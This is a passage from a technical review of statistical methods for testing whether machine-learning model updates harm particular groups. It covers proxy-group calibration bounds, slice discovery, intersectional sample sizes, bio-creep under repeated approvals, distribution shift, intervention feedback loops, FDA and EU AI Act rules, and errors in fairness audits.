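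ECE(f, g) ≤ ECE(f, ĝ) + min(err(ĝ), √(MSE(f) × err(ĝ)))

ECE(f, g) is the average gap between prediction and outcome rate in group g, multiplied by the group's prevalence. The true and proxy groups differ only in the people the proxy misplaces. Each misplaced person can change the total by at most 1, the largest possible gap between a prediction and an outcome, which gives the term err(ĝ). If the model's predictions are usually close to the outcomes, each misplaced person probably contributes less, and the square-root term accounts for that. This term is smaller than err(ĝ) only when the model's squared error is below the proxy's error rate.

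Suppose the true group makes up 10% of inputs, the model's squared error is 0.16, and its calibration error on the proxy group is 0.005. Dividing the bound by 0.1 gives the largest possible average gap within the true group.

| Proxy error | Bound on ECE | Average gap in the true group, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 6 points |
| 1% | 0.015 | 15 points |
| 2% | 0.025 | 25 points |
| 5% | 0.055 | 55 points |

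A proxy's error matters relative to the size of the group. Here, a proxy that is right about 98% of people still allows a gap of 25 points. If a group makes up 2% of inputs, a proxy that placed nobody in the group would also be right 98% of the time.

Bharti and colleagues tested the bound on Californian census records and on 127,118 chest X-rays, hiding attributes that the data contained. Adjusting a model can reduce its squared error and its calibration error on the proxies, but not the proxies' own errors. The table shows the bound for the worst group before and after the researchers multicalibrated a decision tree on the proxy groups.

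| Task | Hidden attributes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Predicting public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Detecting fluid around the lungs | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The adjustment clearly helped, but the remaining bounds are loose. They are weighted by prevalence, so a bound of 0.13 allows an average gap of 26 points in a group that makes up half the population and sets no limit for a group that makes up less than 13%. In the income task, the proxy for white women misclassified 12.2% of people, which probably accounts for most of the 0.13. The proxy for Black women misclassified only 2.7%, but Black women are roughly 3% of Californians, so a proxy that placed nobody in the group would have been about as accurate. Two other X-ray models started with bounds of 0.11 and 0.12, and adjusting them made almost no difference.

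This bound covers the calibration of one model. For a change between two classifiers, the same reasoning gives

μ(g) × [L(new, g) − L(old, g)] ≤ μ(ĝ) × [L(new, ĝ) − L(old, ĝ)] + q

where each loss is an error rate and q is the share of all inputs that the proxy misplaces and on which the two models disagree. A misplaced person for whom both models give the same answer has no effect on the comparison.

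Suppose the group again makes up 10% of inputs, the proxy misplaces 2% of people, and the update leaves accuracy on the proxy group unchanged. Without more information, q could be as high as 2%, so the true group could have lost up to 20 points of accuracy. If the models disagree on 10% of inputs, and no more often on the misplaced people, q is at most 0.2% and the true group can have lost at most two points. The developer can measure q by running both models on the dataset that records group membership, even if it doesn't record outcomes. That dataset has to represent the people who will use the model, since a proxy trained in one region may make more mistakes in another.

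### Groups that nobody named

All of these methods start from attributes that somebody chose. Dai and colleagues instead propose taking groups from the population itself, which they assume is made up of several overlapping clusters whose locations are not known in advance. We can measure a cluster's error by assigning each person to their most likely cluster, or by dividing each person among the clusters. If we divide them, someone with a 70% chance of belonging to cluster A counts as 0.7 of a member of A, and the remaining 0.3 is split among the other clusters. Dividing people accounts for the uncertainty about which cluster they belong to and gives better guarantees for small clusters.

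Dai and colleagues calibrate predictions for every plausible clustering at once, which resembles multicalibration over a large family. A developer can therefore protect a cluster without working out who is in it. The total calibration error over T predictions grows as √T, even if the clusters overlap heavily. The more obvious procedure, finding the clusters first and then calibrating within each one, requires clusters that are far enough apart to tell from one another, and its error grows as T^(2/3). After a million predictions, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the first method, ignoring constants.

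Their result assumes that people with the same features have the same risk, whichever cluster they come from, so it doesn't help a group whose outcomes differ for reasons the features don't record. It also concerns calibration in a model that keeps learning, and doesn't show that an update leaves each cluster no worse off. For a release test, a developer could fit the clusters on development data, freeze them, and treat each one as a listed group.

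Clustering groups similar people whether or not the model performs badly for them, while slice discovery looks directly for groups on which the model fails. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding sets of examples on which a model's loss is well above average and which are similar enough for a person to interpret. The search needs examples that the model did not train on, because a large network makes few mistakes on its training data. Under this definition, a slice can depend on the correct answer as well as the input. Such a slice can help a developer diagnose a fault, but a live system can't use it to choose a model for a new input, because the correct answer isn't known yet.

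Early methods converted images into lists of numbers and looked for clusters of mistakes among them. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that the clusters often lacked a coherent theme, and *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that they were hard to interpret. Newer methods first have people or a language model tag each image, for example with an object's colour and pose, and then look for combinations of tags with many errors. These methods can find only failures that appear in the test images. *FailureAtlas* tries to avoid this limit for image generators by choosing new prompts as it searches.

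Researchers have not measured well how often these searches find real failures. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard evaluation and that error slices have no ground truth. Researchers commonly work around this by using datasets with known weak spots. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores a method by whether each slice it finds consists mostly of examples from one known slice. A good score shows that a method can recover known failures, but it doesn't show what share of the slices it reports are real when the failures aren't known in advance.

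Chance alone can produce many false discoveries. Suppose a search covers 10,000 slices of 50 examples each. Two models have the same underlying accuracy on every slice but disagree on 10% of inputs. About 200 slices will appear to lose at least ten points of accuracy. If the developer scores those 200 on fresh examples, only about four will appear to lose that much again. *GH-ESD* builds a statistical check into its search to guard against this kind of error.

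The number of slices is also an unreliable measure of the number of faults. In a *HiBug2* experiment, fixing one slice improved accuracy on others that overlapped with it, possibly because they shared an underlying weakness. Conversely, *CB-SLICE* warns that one broad slice, such as men with blond hair, may contain several distinct failures.

Frozen clusters and combinations of attributes can serve as the listed groups in a release test for an updated model. Slice discovery can suggest groups to add to the list before the next test.

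### When groups become too small

Combining attributes quickly leaves few test examples in each group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European case with 2,592 groups, not counting age. The table applies this case to 100,000 test examples, assuming they are spread evenly across the groups.

| Attributes combined | Groups | Examples per group |
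|---|---|---|
| Three yes/no attributes | 8 | 12,500 |
| Plus three categories of gender | 24 | 4,167 |
| Plus nine ethnic backgrounds | 216 | 463 |
| Plus twelve nationalities or localities | 2,592 | 39 |

Real populations are uneven, so many of these groups would have no examples. The release test described earlier needed about 690 examples per group, even for two models that usually agreed.

Kearns and colleagues deal with this by multiplying a group's disparity by its share of the population before comparing it with the limit. Hsu and colleagues describe the weighting as a concession to statistics, because estimates for small groups are less accurate. With a limit of 0.01, a group with less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a disparity of 100 percentage points would pass. Foulds (2019) complained in a lecture that the definition "punts on small groups" to prove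 its guarantees. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that it violates "minimal justice", the principle that the standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination.

They also argue that the weighting discourages developers from collecting data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group with 1% of the examples. The weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted disparity rises to 0.14. A model that passed at a limit of 0.05 now fails, although it treats nobody differently. The auditor can avoid this by using the group's share of the population instead of its share of the dataset, since collecting more examples doesn't change the population share, but this doesn't answer the objection about minimal justice.

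Himmelreich and colleagues suggest setting the same minimum performance for every group and testing it in one of two ways. An "optimist" passes the model unless the data show that a group is below the minimum, while a "pessimist" passes it only if the data show that every group is above. Suppose the minimum is 70% accuracy and a group has 20 test examples. Under their formulas, the optimist would require at least 11 correct answers and the pessimist at least 17. With 1,000 examples, both thresholds are within about three percentage points of 70%.

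The optimist's test has the same flaw as the "no detected harm" rule: groups with the least data pass it most easily. The pessimist's test requires the same standard of proof for small groups as for large ones, but a group with too few examples can then block every update. Keeping the old model can also leave that group worse off, because the blocked update might have helped it. Statistics can show how likely a test is to approve a harmful update or block a helpful one, but the developer has to decide which mistake is worse.

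A group can also get worse after an update and still meet a minimum standard. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, it is still above 70%, so it passes under either test. A developer who has promised that no group will get worse must also compare the old and new models.

### Who chooses the family

The choice of groups determines whose losses count, and it can't be derived mathematically. Kearns and colleagues mention Facebook's hate-speech rules, which the news organisation ProPublica described in 2017. The rules protected any combination of listed attributes, including race, sex and religion. They therefore protected Black women but not Black children, because age was not on the list. Even with every combination allowed, someone still had to decide which attributes to list.

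Making the family of groups as rich as data and computing time allow relies less on anyone's judgement about which groups matter, but somebody still has to choose the features, the form of the groups and the minimum size. In the hospital study, for example, a family built only from demographic attributes would have left out the group of patients without laboratory results.

Dai and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that demographic categories only approximate the shared experiences that make a group matter. Equal performance across rigid categories therefore isn't necessarily fair. They respond by letting groups emerge from the population, but they don't claim that this settles the matter. The features and the assumed shape of the clusters still affect which groups emerge, and outsiders may find these choices harder to notice than a missing category on a list.

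A bias bounty lets more people choose which groups to check, since anyone who can enter can propose a group. But each entry must also include a model that works better for that group, and people in a small group may know that the system serves them badly without being able to build a better model.

The judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried that recognising one combined group would lead to many more. In a release test, each added group makes a good update more likely to fail by chance. A developer who leaves a group out for that reason should say so before the test, while people in that group can still object.

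## Repeated updates and changing populations

A release test limits how much worse a model can perform for a group after one update, in the population that supplied the test data. If performance for a group drops by one point with each update, ten updates can each pass a valid test and together leave the group ten points worse off. The population can also change after the test, and a model can change the outcomes that developers use to train its successor.

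### Which version to compare against

How far a group's accuracy can drift depends on which version each test uses as the reference. For example, suppose a group has 80% accuracy under the original model and the tolerance is one point. The developer proposes seven models in turn, and their true accuracies for the group are 84%, 83%, 82%, 81%, 80%, 79% and 78%. The table ignores sampling error.

| Reference version | Models approved | Final accuracy |
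|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | All seven | 78% |
| Original version | The first six | 79% |
| Best approved version so far | The first two | 83% |

Testing against the last version does not limit a group's total loss. Testing against the original keeps the group within a point of where it started, but the group can still lose everything it has gained since. Only the third rule protects gains, and the guarantee for pointer decision lists relies on it.

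The third rule also takes the most work to apply. The developer has to keep old versions in working order and score them on fresh data, because the best recorded score was probably due in part to a lucky sample. If nobody knows which version was best for a group, the new model has to pass a comparison with every old version. By the intersection-union argument, these extra comparisons don't raise the risk of a harmful release, but they do make a good model more likely to fail. Different groups may also have done best under different versions, and one retrained model may not be able to match every group's best result.

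Drug regulators call this drift "bio-creep". Each new drug is approved because a trial shows it is not much worse than the current one, but after several rounds the approved drug may be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software. They call an update acceptable if no measure falls more than a set margin below the reference version and at least one improves. Their simulations used a five-point margin and measured sensitivity (the share of ill patients the model detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They point out that a regulator could also score subgroups separately.

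In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Any single update looked like a reasonable trade, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The table shows average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

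| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Test against the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

When each model was tested against the previous version, performance fell by more than seven points in the first simulation, despite the five-point margin. Testing against the original model prevented that, but in the second simulation it allowed models that lost about half of the earlier improvement. The last policy, which also used a stricter error limit, did well in both simulations.

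That policy approves good models more slowly. When every proposal improved both measures by 4%, sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 75.3% under that policy and 77.1% when proposals were tested against the last version. Feng and colleagues designed the first two simulations to provoke mistakes, so the results show that bio-creep can happen but not how often real developers cause it.

### How the permitted error adds up

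Each test also has some chance of approving a harmful model. If that chance is at most 5%, and a developer submits 20 harmful models over several years, each tested separately on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

To keep the total at 5% forever, the developer can shrink the limit with each test, for example by starting at 2.5% and halving it each time. The tenth test would then have a limit of about 0.005%. Under the assumptions used earlier for a single group with a five-point tolerance, that raises the number of examples required from 250 to about 900. The number keeps growing with each test, and small improvements become very hard to approve.

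Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. They allowed 0.2 bad approvals per 15 rounds, so a developer who submits a model every round and divides the allowance evenly can test each at about 1.3%. Each test uses part of the allowance when it starts and returns it when it drops out of the window. This limit still permits up to one expected bad approval in 75 rounds, which is less than a year and a half of weekly updates.

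The other policy lets the developer earn back some of the allowance whenever a model proves better than the previous benchmark. Approval alone doesn't earn any back, because the developer could then gain unlimited allowance by alternating between two models that are each acceptable replacements for the other.

Neither policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

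### When the population changes

These guarantees assume a constant population. In a further simulation, Feng and colleagues alternated which model performed better, the old or the new. The strict policy approved models while they were ahead, then kept them after they fell behind. Its final sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating.

A certificate can also fail because the mix of people in a group changes. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients over 65 live in nursing homes. A new model is three points more accurate than the old one for those living at home and seven points less accurate for nursing-home residents. The group gains 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 point, so the update passes. If the hospital later takes on several nursing homes and their residents' share rises to 50%, the same update lowers the group's accuracy by two points, even though the model and its accuracy for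 each kind of patient are unchanged.

Population shifts can be large. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) compared two American health surveys linked to death records. Among white participants, 37.3% died within 15 years in the first survey and 18.7% in the second. The first survey had twice the share of people aged 75 or over, and death rates were much closer within each age band. Much of the difference therefore probably came from who was in each sample.

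The simplest protection is to list the parts of a group separately. If the update had passed with a two-point tolerance for both nursing-home residents and patients living at home, no mixture of the two could have lost more than two points. This holds however the proportions change, provided the people within each part stay the same.

A developer can extend this idea to gradual shifts by using weights. Let w(x) be how much more common the input x is in the later population than in the test population. In the example, w is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for nursing-home residents and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the others. Weighting each test example by w turns an average over the test population into an average over the later one. For a model f that predicts probabilities,

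E_later[y − f(x)] = E_test[w(x) × (y − f(x))]

The developer usually doesn't know w in advance, but can choose a family of plausible weight functions c and train the model so that the weighted error is at most α for every one of them. A weight function works like a group with partial membership, so this is a version of multiaccuracy. Since y − f(x) is never larger than 1 in size, replacing w with any c in the family gives

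|E_later[y − f(x)]| ≤ α + E_test|w(x) − c(x)|

The second term is small if some function in the family is close to the real shift. Kim and colleagues use this relationship to prove what they call universal adaptability, which means that a model trained without any data from the later population can estimate that population's average outcome nearly as well as a standard method that uses such data to compute the weights.

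The result has three main assumptions. People with the same recorded features must have the same risk in both populations. Everyone in the later population must resemble someone in the test population, because reweighting cannot account for people who were absent. The family must also contain a good approximation to the shift. A richer family covers more shifts but requires more data, especially if it includes very large weights, which make averages noisy.

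Kim and colleagues tested the method by training a model on the first health survey and using it to estimate death rates in the second. Multicalibration reduced the overall error from 1.1 points to 0.5. The error also fell in every listed group except people aged 75 or over, for whom it rose from 0.5 points to 2.2. If this had been an update to a deployed model, people in that group would have received worse estimates of their average risk.

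In another experiment, they estimated voter turnout in artificial populations that differed more and more from the survey they had trained on. A model multicalibrated with the family of decision trees did well when a decision tree had also generated the shift, but made considerable errors when the shift came from a logistic model, which is outside that family.

An accurate average doesn't show that an update is harmless, because errors can cancel. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach to prediction and uncertainty estimates, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration partly holds after a shift. To test a release, the developer can replace y − f(x) in the formulas with the new model's loss minus the old model's. If the weighted rise in loss is within the tolerance for every c in the family, the rise in the later population exceeds the tolerance by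 at most the average gap between w and the closest c.

None of this helps if the relationship between features and outcomes changes, for example because a new treatment makes a disease less deadly. For models that keep learning, the online methods of Lee and colleagues allow for such changes. Their framework also covers adaptive regret, which compares a model with the alternatives over every stretch of time, so good performance in some periods can't offset poor performance in another.

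### When the model changes the outcomes

Sometimes the relationship changes because people act on the model's predictions. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. The score rates patients on a certain drug as high risk, so doctors take them off the drug, and fewer of them end up in hospital. A model retrained on the original prescriptions and the later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger. Similarly, a successful flu vaccination campaign can make vaccination look unnecessary.

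The table shows 1,000 patients a year whose risk of admission is 30% without extra care and 10% with it. Doctors give extra care to anyone with a score above 20%, and the developer retrains the model every year on the previous year's outcomes.

| Year | Score | Extra care | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 300 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 300 |

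Releasing the retrained model would triple admissions, but a release test at the end of year 1 would favour it. Only 10% of the patients were admitted, so the average squared error is 0.13 for the old score of 30% and 0.09 for the new score of 10%. The new model is also calibrated on every combination of old and new scores, the condition that earlier ruled out any increase in decision loss. But that argument assumed that outcomes would be the same whichever model was in use, which is false here. The groups most exposed to this mistake are those the old model helped most, because their recorded risk has fallen furthest.

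The scores sometimes settle instead of swinging back and forth. Liley and colleagues study the case where a higher score leads to more intervention and so to a lower risk. Exactly one score then correctly predicts the risk that remains after people have acted on it. If a one-point rise in the score near that level cuts the remaining risk by a point or more, repeated retraining generally leads to scores that alternate between two values. The scores settle if the response is weak enough.

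Repeated retraining can also do harm when the scores converge. Suppose a patient's risk of admission is 30% minus half the score the doctor sees. The first score, 30%, prompts enough care to reduce the risk to 15%. Retraining then gives scores of 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%. At 20% the model is perfectly calibrated, but a third more patients are admitted than when it was first used. Liley and colleagues show more generally that the stable score need not be the one that prevents the most bad outcomes for a given budget.

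The same effect can make a better training method look worse. In one simulation, a crude model that gave only two different scores was off by 12.4 points on average. A more suitable model would have been off by 5.6 points if nobody had acted on the crude model's scores. When people did act on those scores, the more suitable model was off by 19.7 points, and a hospital might have concluded that the better method was at fault.

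Liley and colleagues discuss several remedies. A developer can record doctors' actions and model their effect, but this usually requires measuring patients more than once between the prediction and the outcome. Another option is to keep the score fixed and improve the response to it. The most direct remedy is a hold-out set, a random sample of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, so their outcomes show the risk without the score's influence.

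A hold-out set has an ethical drawback, because the patients in it lose whatever benefit the score brings. It also provides little data on small groups. If a hospital holds out 5% of 100,000 patients, a group that makes up 1% of patients will have only about 50 people in the sample.

To find out whether a new score leaves patients worse off, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to the old or new score. It would also lose the advantage of paired evaluation, because each patient's care can follow only one score. For a group with a 10% admission rate under both scores and a tolerance of two percentage points, the hospital would need about 2,800 patients per score, based on the normal approximation.

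The problem doesn't arise if nobody acts on the predictions. For example, a score used only to tell patients what to expect can be retrained in the ordinary way.

### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a series of updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that such a plan list the specific changes, explain how they will be developed, tested and released, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a change that fails the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new application. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and lists that version as final.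 The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in federal law.

The law also deals with the choice of reference version. Many devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, FDA guidance requires the maker to compare the new device with the version from before those changes. This prevents successive planned updates from gradually lowering the standard of comparison. But once the FDA has cleared a version that includes the changes, that version can serve as the reference for later devices, so losses could still build up across clearances. The comparison applies to new applications, so the plan itself has to specify which version each planned update will be tested against.

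Under the guidance, a plan's methods should keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations". A planned change may also concern performance for a defined subpopulation, according to Mondaq. These aims differ from preventing any group from getting worse, because a device can lose accuracy for a group and still be safe and effective for it.

Liley and colleagues criticised the agency's original 2019 proposal because monitoring and retraining on real-world outcomes can repeat the mistake in the admissions example. A plan can avoid this by stating how the developer will separate a patient's underlying risk from the effect of care given because of the old score.

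The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. It requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and documented at the initial assessment don't count as substantial.

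Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies. Their technical documentation must also report accuracy for the specific groups they intend the system to be used on. For systems that keep learning, Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. These provisions make losses in particular groups easier to detect, but they don't require each group to do at least as well under a new version as under the old one.

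As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so developers need to check the current text for the date that applies to their system.

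## How audits of an update go wrong

A developer tests an update before releasing it and controls every part of the test. Regulators, customers and researchers often ask only after the release whether the update left some group worse off. These auditors usually have fewer labelled examples than the developer and less access to the models, and the developer may change the model again while they work.

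### Measuring the gap instead of the group

Fairness audits often check whether an update widened or narrowed the gap between two groups. Ceross and Zhu study this question under conditions that favour the auditor, who has both the updated model and a frozen copy of the original. In each of ten reporting periods, the auditor scores both models on the same fresh labelled examples and measures the size of each model's gap in, say, the false-positive rate (the share of negative cases the model wrongly flags). The auditor then subtracts the frozen model's gap from the updated model's and averages the ten differences.

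The estimate can still be badly off, because the size of a gap is never negative. Suppose the frozen model's false-positive rate is 50% in both groups, and the update raises it to 55% in the smaller group only, so the gap grows from zero to five points. In each period the auditor has 500 negative cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger one. The frozen model's measured gap might be +2 points in one period and −3 in the next. These errors would average out over many periods if the auditor kept the signs. When the auditor averages only the sizes, the frozen model appears to have a gap of 1.99 points. The updated model's true gap is two standard errors from zero, so its measured gap rarely changes sign, and the average overstatement is only 0.04 points. On average, the auditor reports a rise of 5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points instead of five.

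Averaging over more periods doesn't reduce the bias, because every period has the same bias. With ten periods the estimates vary about a third as much as with one, but they cluster around 3.05. A standard 95% interval contained the true change in only 12% of 2,000 simulated audits. Having more examples in each period does reduce the bias. With 25 examples from one group and 100 from the other, the average estimate would be 0.86 points. The bias can also hide an improvement. If the frozen model had the five-point gap and the update removed it, the audit would show a fall of about three points.

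An auditor can check whether a group got worse without measuring the gap. The change in the group's own rate is a difference between two averages, so it doesn't have the gap's bias. In this example, the ten periods supply 5,000 negative cases from the smaller group. At the level of agreement between models that Ceross and Zhu simulated, the standard error of that group's five-point rise is about 0.7 points. The same data are therefore more than enough to show that the group got worse, even though they are misleading about the gap.

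The gap between groups can also narrow while one group's own results get worse. Ceross and Zhu compared regularly updated and frozen models that predicted employment from US census records in 29 states. When every record counted equally, the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people was 0.69 points smaller under the updated models than under the frozen ones, but the rate for Black people was 0.56 points higher. When each record was weighted by the number of people it represents, the gap was 0.53 points larger under the updated models and the rate for Black people was 1.06 points higher. These figures describe only the records used and come without a margin of error, but they show that changing the weights alone can reverse an auditor's finding about the gap.

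### More conclusions and more mistakes

An auditor usually reaches a verdict by drawing an interval around an estimate. Ceross and Zhu's auditor declares that the gap has shrunk or grown only if the whole interval is on one side of zero and more than half a point away from it.

There are several ways to compute a bootstrap interval. The percentile interval covers the middle 95% of the resampled estimates. The basic interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −4 to +1, the basic interval runs from −5 to 0. Both intervals have the same width and use the same data but can lead to different verdicts. The table shows 2,000 simulated audits of the gap in true-positive rates, with 1,250 examples per period.

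| Interval | Contains the true change | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, from smaller resamples | 78.6% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

Switching from the percentile to the basic interval produced nearly five times as many correct verdicts, but it also raised the share of wrong verdicts from 3.7% to 10.3%. In 13 of the 43 wrong verdicts, the auditor declared a reduction in the gap that had not happened. In one audit, the gap had grown by 2.1 points but was estimated to have fallen by 1.9. The auditor reached no verdict with the percentile interval but declared a reduction with the interval from smaller resamples.

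No method was best in every setting. Across 64 other simulated settings, the basic interval contained the true change less often than the percentile interval in 41 and more often in 19. A more cautious method guarantees 95% coverage, but it produced no verdict in any of the 2,000 audits of the five-point example. An auditor who tries several methods and reports the one that produces a verdict will tend to choose one that is wrong more often. The auditor should therefore choose both the method and the margin before seeing the data. Ceross and Zhu also ask auditors to explain how they sampled and labelled the examples.

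### When the owner changes the model again

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* that an algorithm changed without notice while researchers were examining it for a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook. They also warn that a company that recognises an auditor's queries can answer them differently from its users' queries, and show that hiding which queries count towards the audit makes this easier to catch.

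A company may also have honest reasons to replace a model before a long audit ends. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which replacements would not change the audit's finding. The company gives the auditor a sample of inputs with the current model's answers and specifies the class of models it may use next, such as neural networks in place of a linear rule. The auditor estimates the property under audit, then looks for models in the new class whose value for that property is the same within a tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call these models the "prospect class". A weak audit has to find only one of them, while a strong audit has to find all of them. An earlier approach accepted a replacement only if it agreed with the old model on enough inputs to reconstruct that model, which ruled out almost any real update.

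Preserving statistical parity, the size of the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions, is a much weaker requirement than leaving each group no worse off. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, a new model that approves 30% of men and 20% of women preserves statistical parity. So does one that approves 50% of men and 60% of women, because the definition ignores which group is ahead. A model could even keep both rates the same while approving the wrong applicants.

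If the owner may choose any model in the class, the auditor's estimates must be accurate for all of them, so the amount of data needed again depends on how varied the class is. VC dimension measures this variety using every yes/no pattern the models can produce, whereas Ajarra and Basu's alternative, the statistical parity (SP) dimension, counts only patterns that treat the groups differently.

In their example, each model is a straight line that separates approved from rejected applicants on a chart of two features. For three applicants who don't all lie on one line, these models can produce all eight patterns of approval and rejection, so the VC dimension is 3. Suppose two of the applicants are women and one is a man. The approval rate is 0, ½ or 1 for the women and 0 or 1 for the man, so the eight patterns produce only five differences between the rates (−1, −½, 0, ½ and 1). The SP dimension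 is the base-2 logarithm of five, or about 2.3.

The number of examples a weak audit needs grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension, which is never larger than the VC dimension. But Ajarra and Basu find that auditing and learning need similar amounts of data, up to constant factors, so auditing saves little data in practice. They also prove that no auditor can give this guarantee for a class with infinite VC dimension.

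Measuring one finished model is much easier. About 770 examples from each group are enough to estimate the difference in approval rates to within five points with 95% confidence, however complex the model is. For a list of 1,000 possible replacements, Ajarra and Basu's formula gives about 86,000 examples at the same precision, though such formulas tend to overstate the number needed. An auditor who can return after the update would do better to test the model the owner chose. Approving a class in advance is useful mainly when the auditor gets only one visit.

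Ajarra and Basu tested strong audits on the COMPAS records and on a dataset of student performance. The audited model was a logistic regression, and the owner planned to replace it with a neural network or a random forest. Neither class can be listed in full, so they drew models at random from each and estimated the share that matched the audited model. With 1,000 labelled examples, the estimated share was within half a percentage point of the true one. But the estimate of statistical parity was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 on the student data, while the tolerance for a match was 0.5 points. With errors that large, an auditor could approve replacements that match the wrong value. They also write that the error for matching models stayed below the tolerance, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

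### Auditors who search as they go

Most auditors find a failure, look for more like it, and stop when they are convinced or run out of money, rather than working through a fixed list of tests. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid under this kind of repeated checking. The confidence bounds of Cherian and Candès let an auditor pick groups after seeing the results, but only within an already labelled test set.

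*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for auditors who choose each example in light of the last. It tests the hypothesis that the model's average score is at least q on every group that makes up at least a share ε of inputs. In one experiment, q was 85% accuracy and ε was 5%. At each step, the auditor picks any group with a share of at least ε, draws a random input from it, and has the model's answer scored. Before seeing the score, the auditor bets imaginary money against the model, as in the label-by-label test of Zhou, Xie and Liu.

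Suppose the auditor bets as if the group's accuracy were 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60/0.85 = 0.71. If the group's true accuracy is 85%, the multiplier averages 1, and if the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses money on average. So when the hypothesis is true, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is still at most 5%, whichever groups the auditor picks. If the group's accuracy is 60%, the money typically grows by about 20% per label and reaches 20 units after about 16 labels.

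Almost no model literally satisfies the hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers every set of inputs above the minimum size. For example, if a deterministic model is wrong on 1% of inputs, those inputs plus another 4% that it gets right form a group with 80% accuracy. But an auditor has to choose groups before seeing the scores, and can win bets only by choosing ones where failures are likely. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore means that the auditor found a real and predictable weakness, though an auditor who searches badly may fail to reject it even when such a weakness exists.

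To let a model pass, Zhou and colleagues add a second hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing groups within a budget of m labels. They prove that no valid test can have more than the permitted 5% chance of rejecting this hypothesis before the budget runs out. The second series of bets therefore starts once the budget runs out, and its money grows when the model does well on the groups that the auditor keeps choosing. If it reaches 20 units, the model has passed this audit. A pass shows that no failing group exists only if the strategy would eventually find one if it existed, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

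One automated auditor trains a small set of neural networks after each label to predict where the model fails, then samples from the 5% of inputs where they predict it will do worst. When it can't find a weak group of that size, it explores inputs whose scores might be low. The most successful betting scheme used past scores to choose what failure rate to bet on. It also spread its stake over many possible starting times, since an auditor often needs a while to find a weak spot.

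The researchers first simulated a model that was weak at chemistry, using 448 graduate-level science questions. An auditor who knew the weakness from the start could prove it with 15 to 25 labels. The adaptive auditor had to discover it, but did so far more often than auditors with fixed plans, who frequently passed the faulty model. Zhou and colleagues warn that people may mistake such a pass for evidence that the model is robust.

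They then audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human readers' 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% on individual topics. With the standard set at 83%, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak topics, and the same betting scheme again worked best. The search was fairly easy because 11 of the 28 topics were below the standard, and a group with 5% of inputs would be harder to find.

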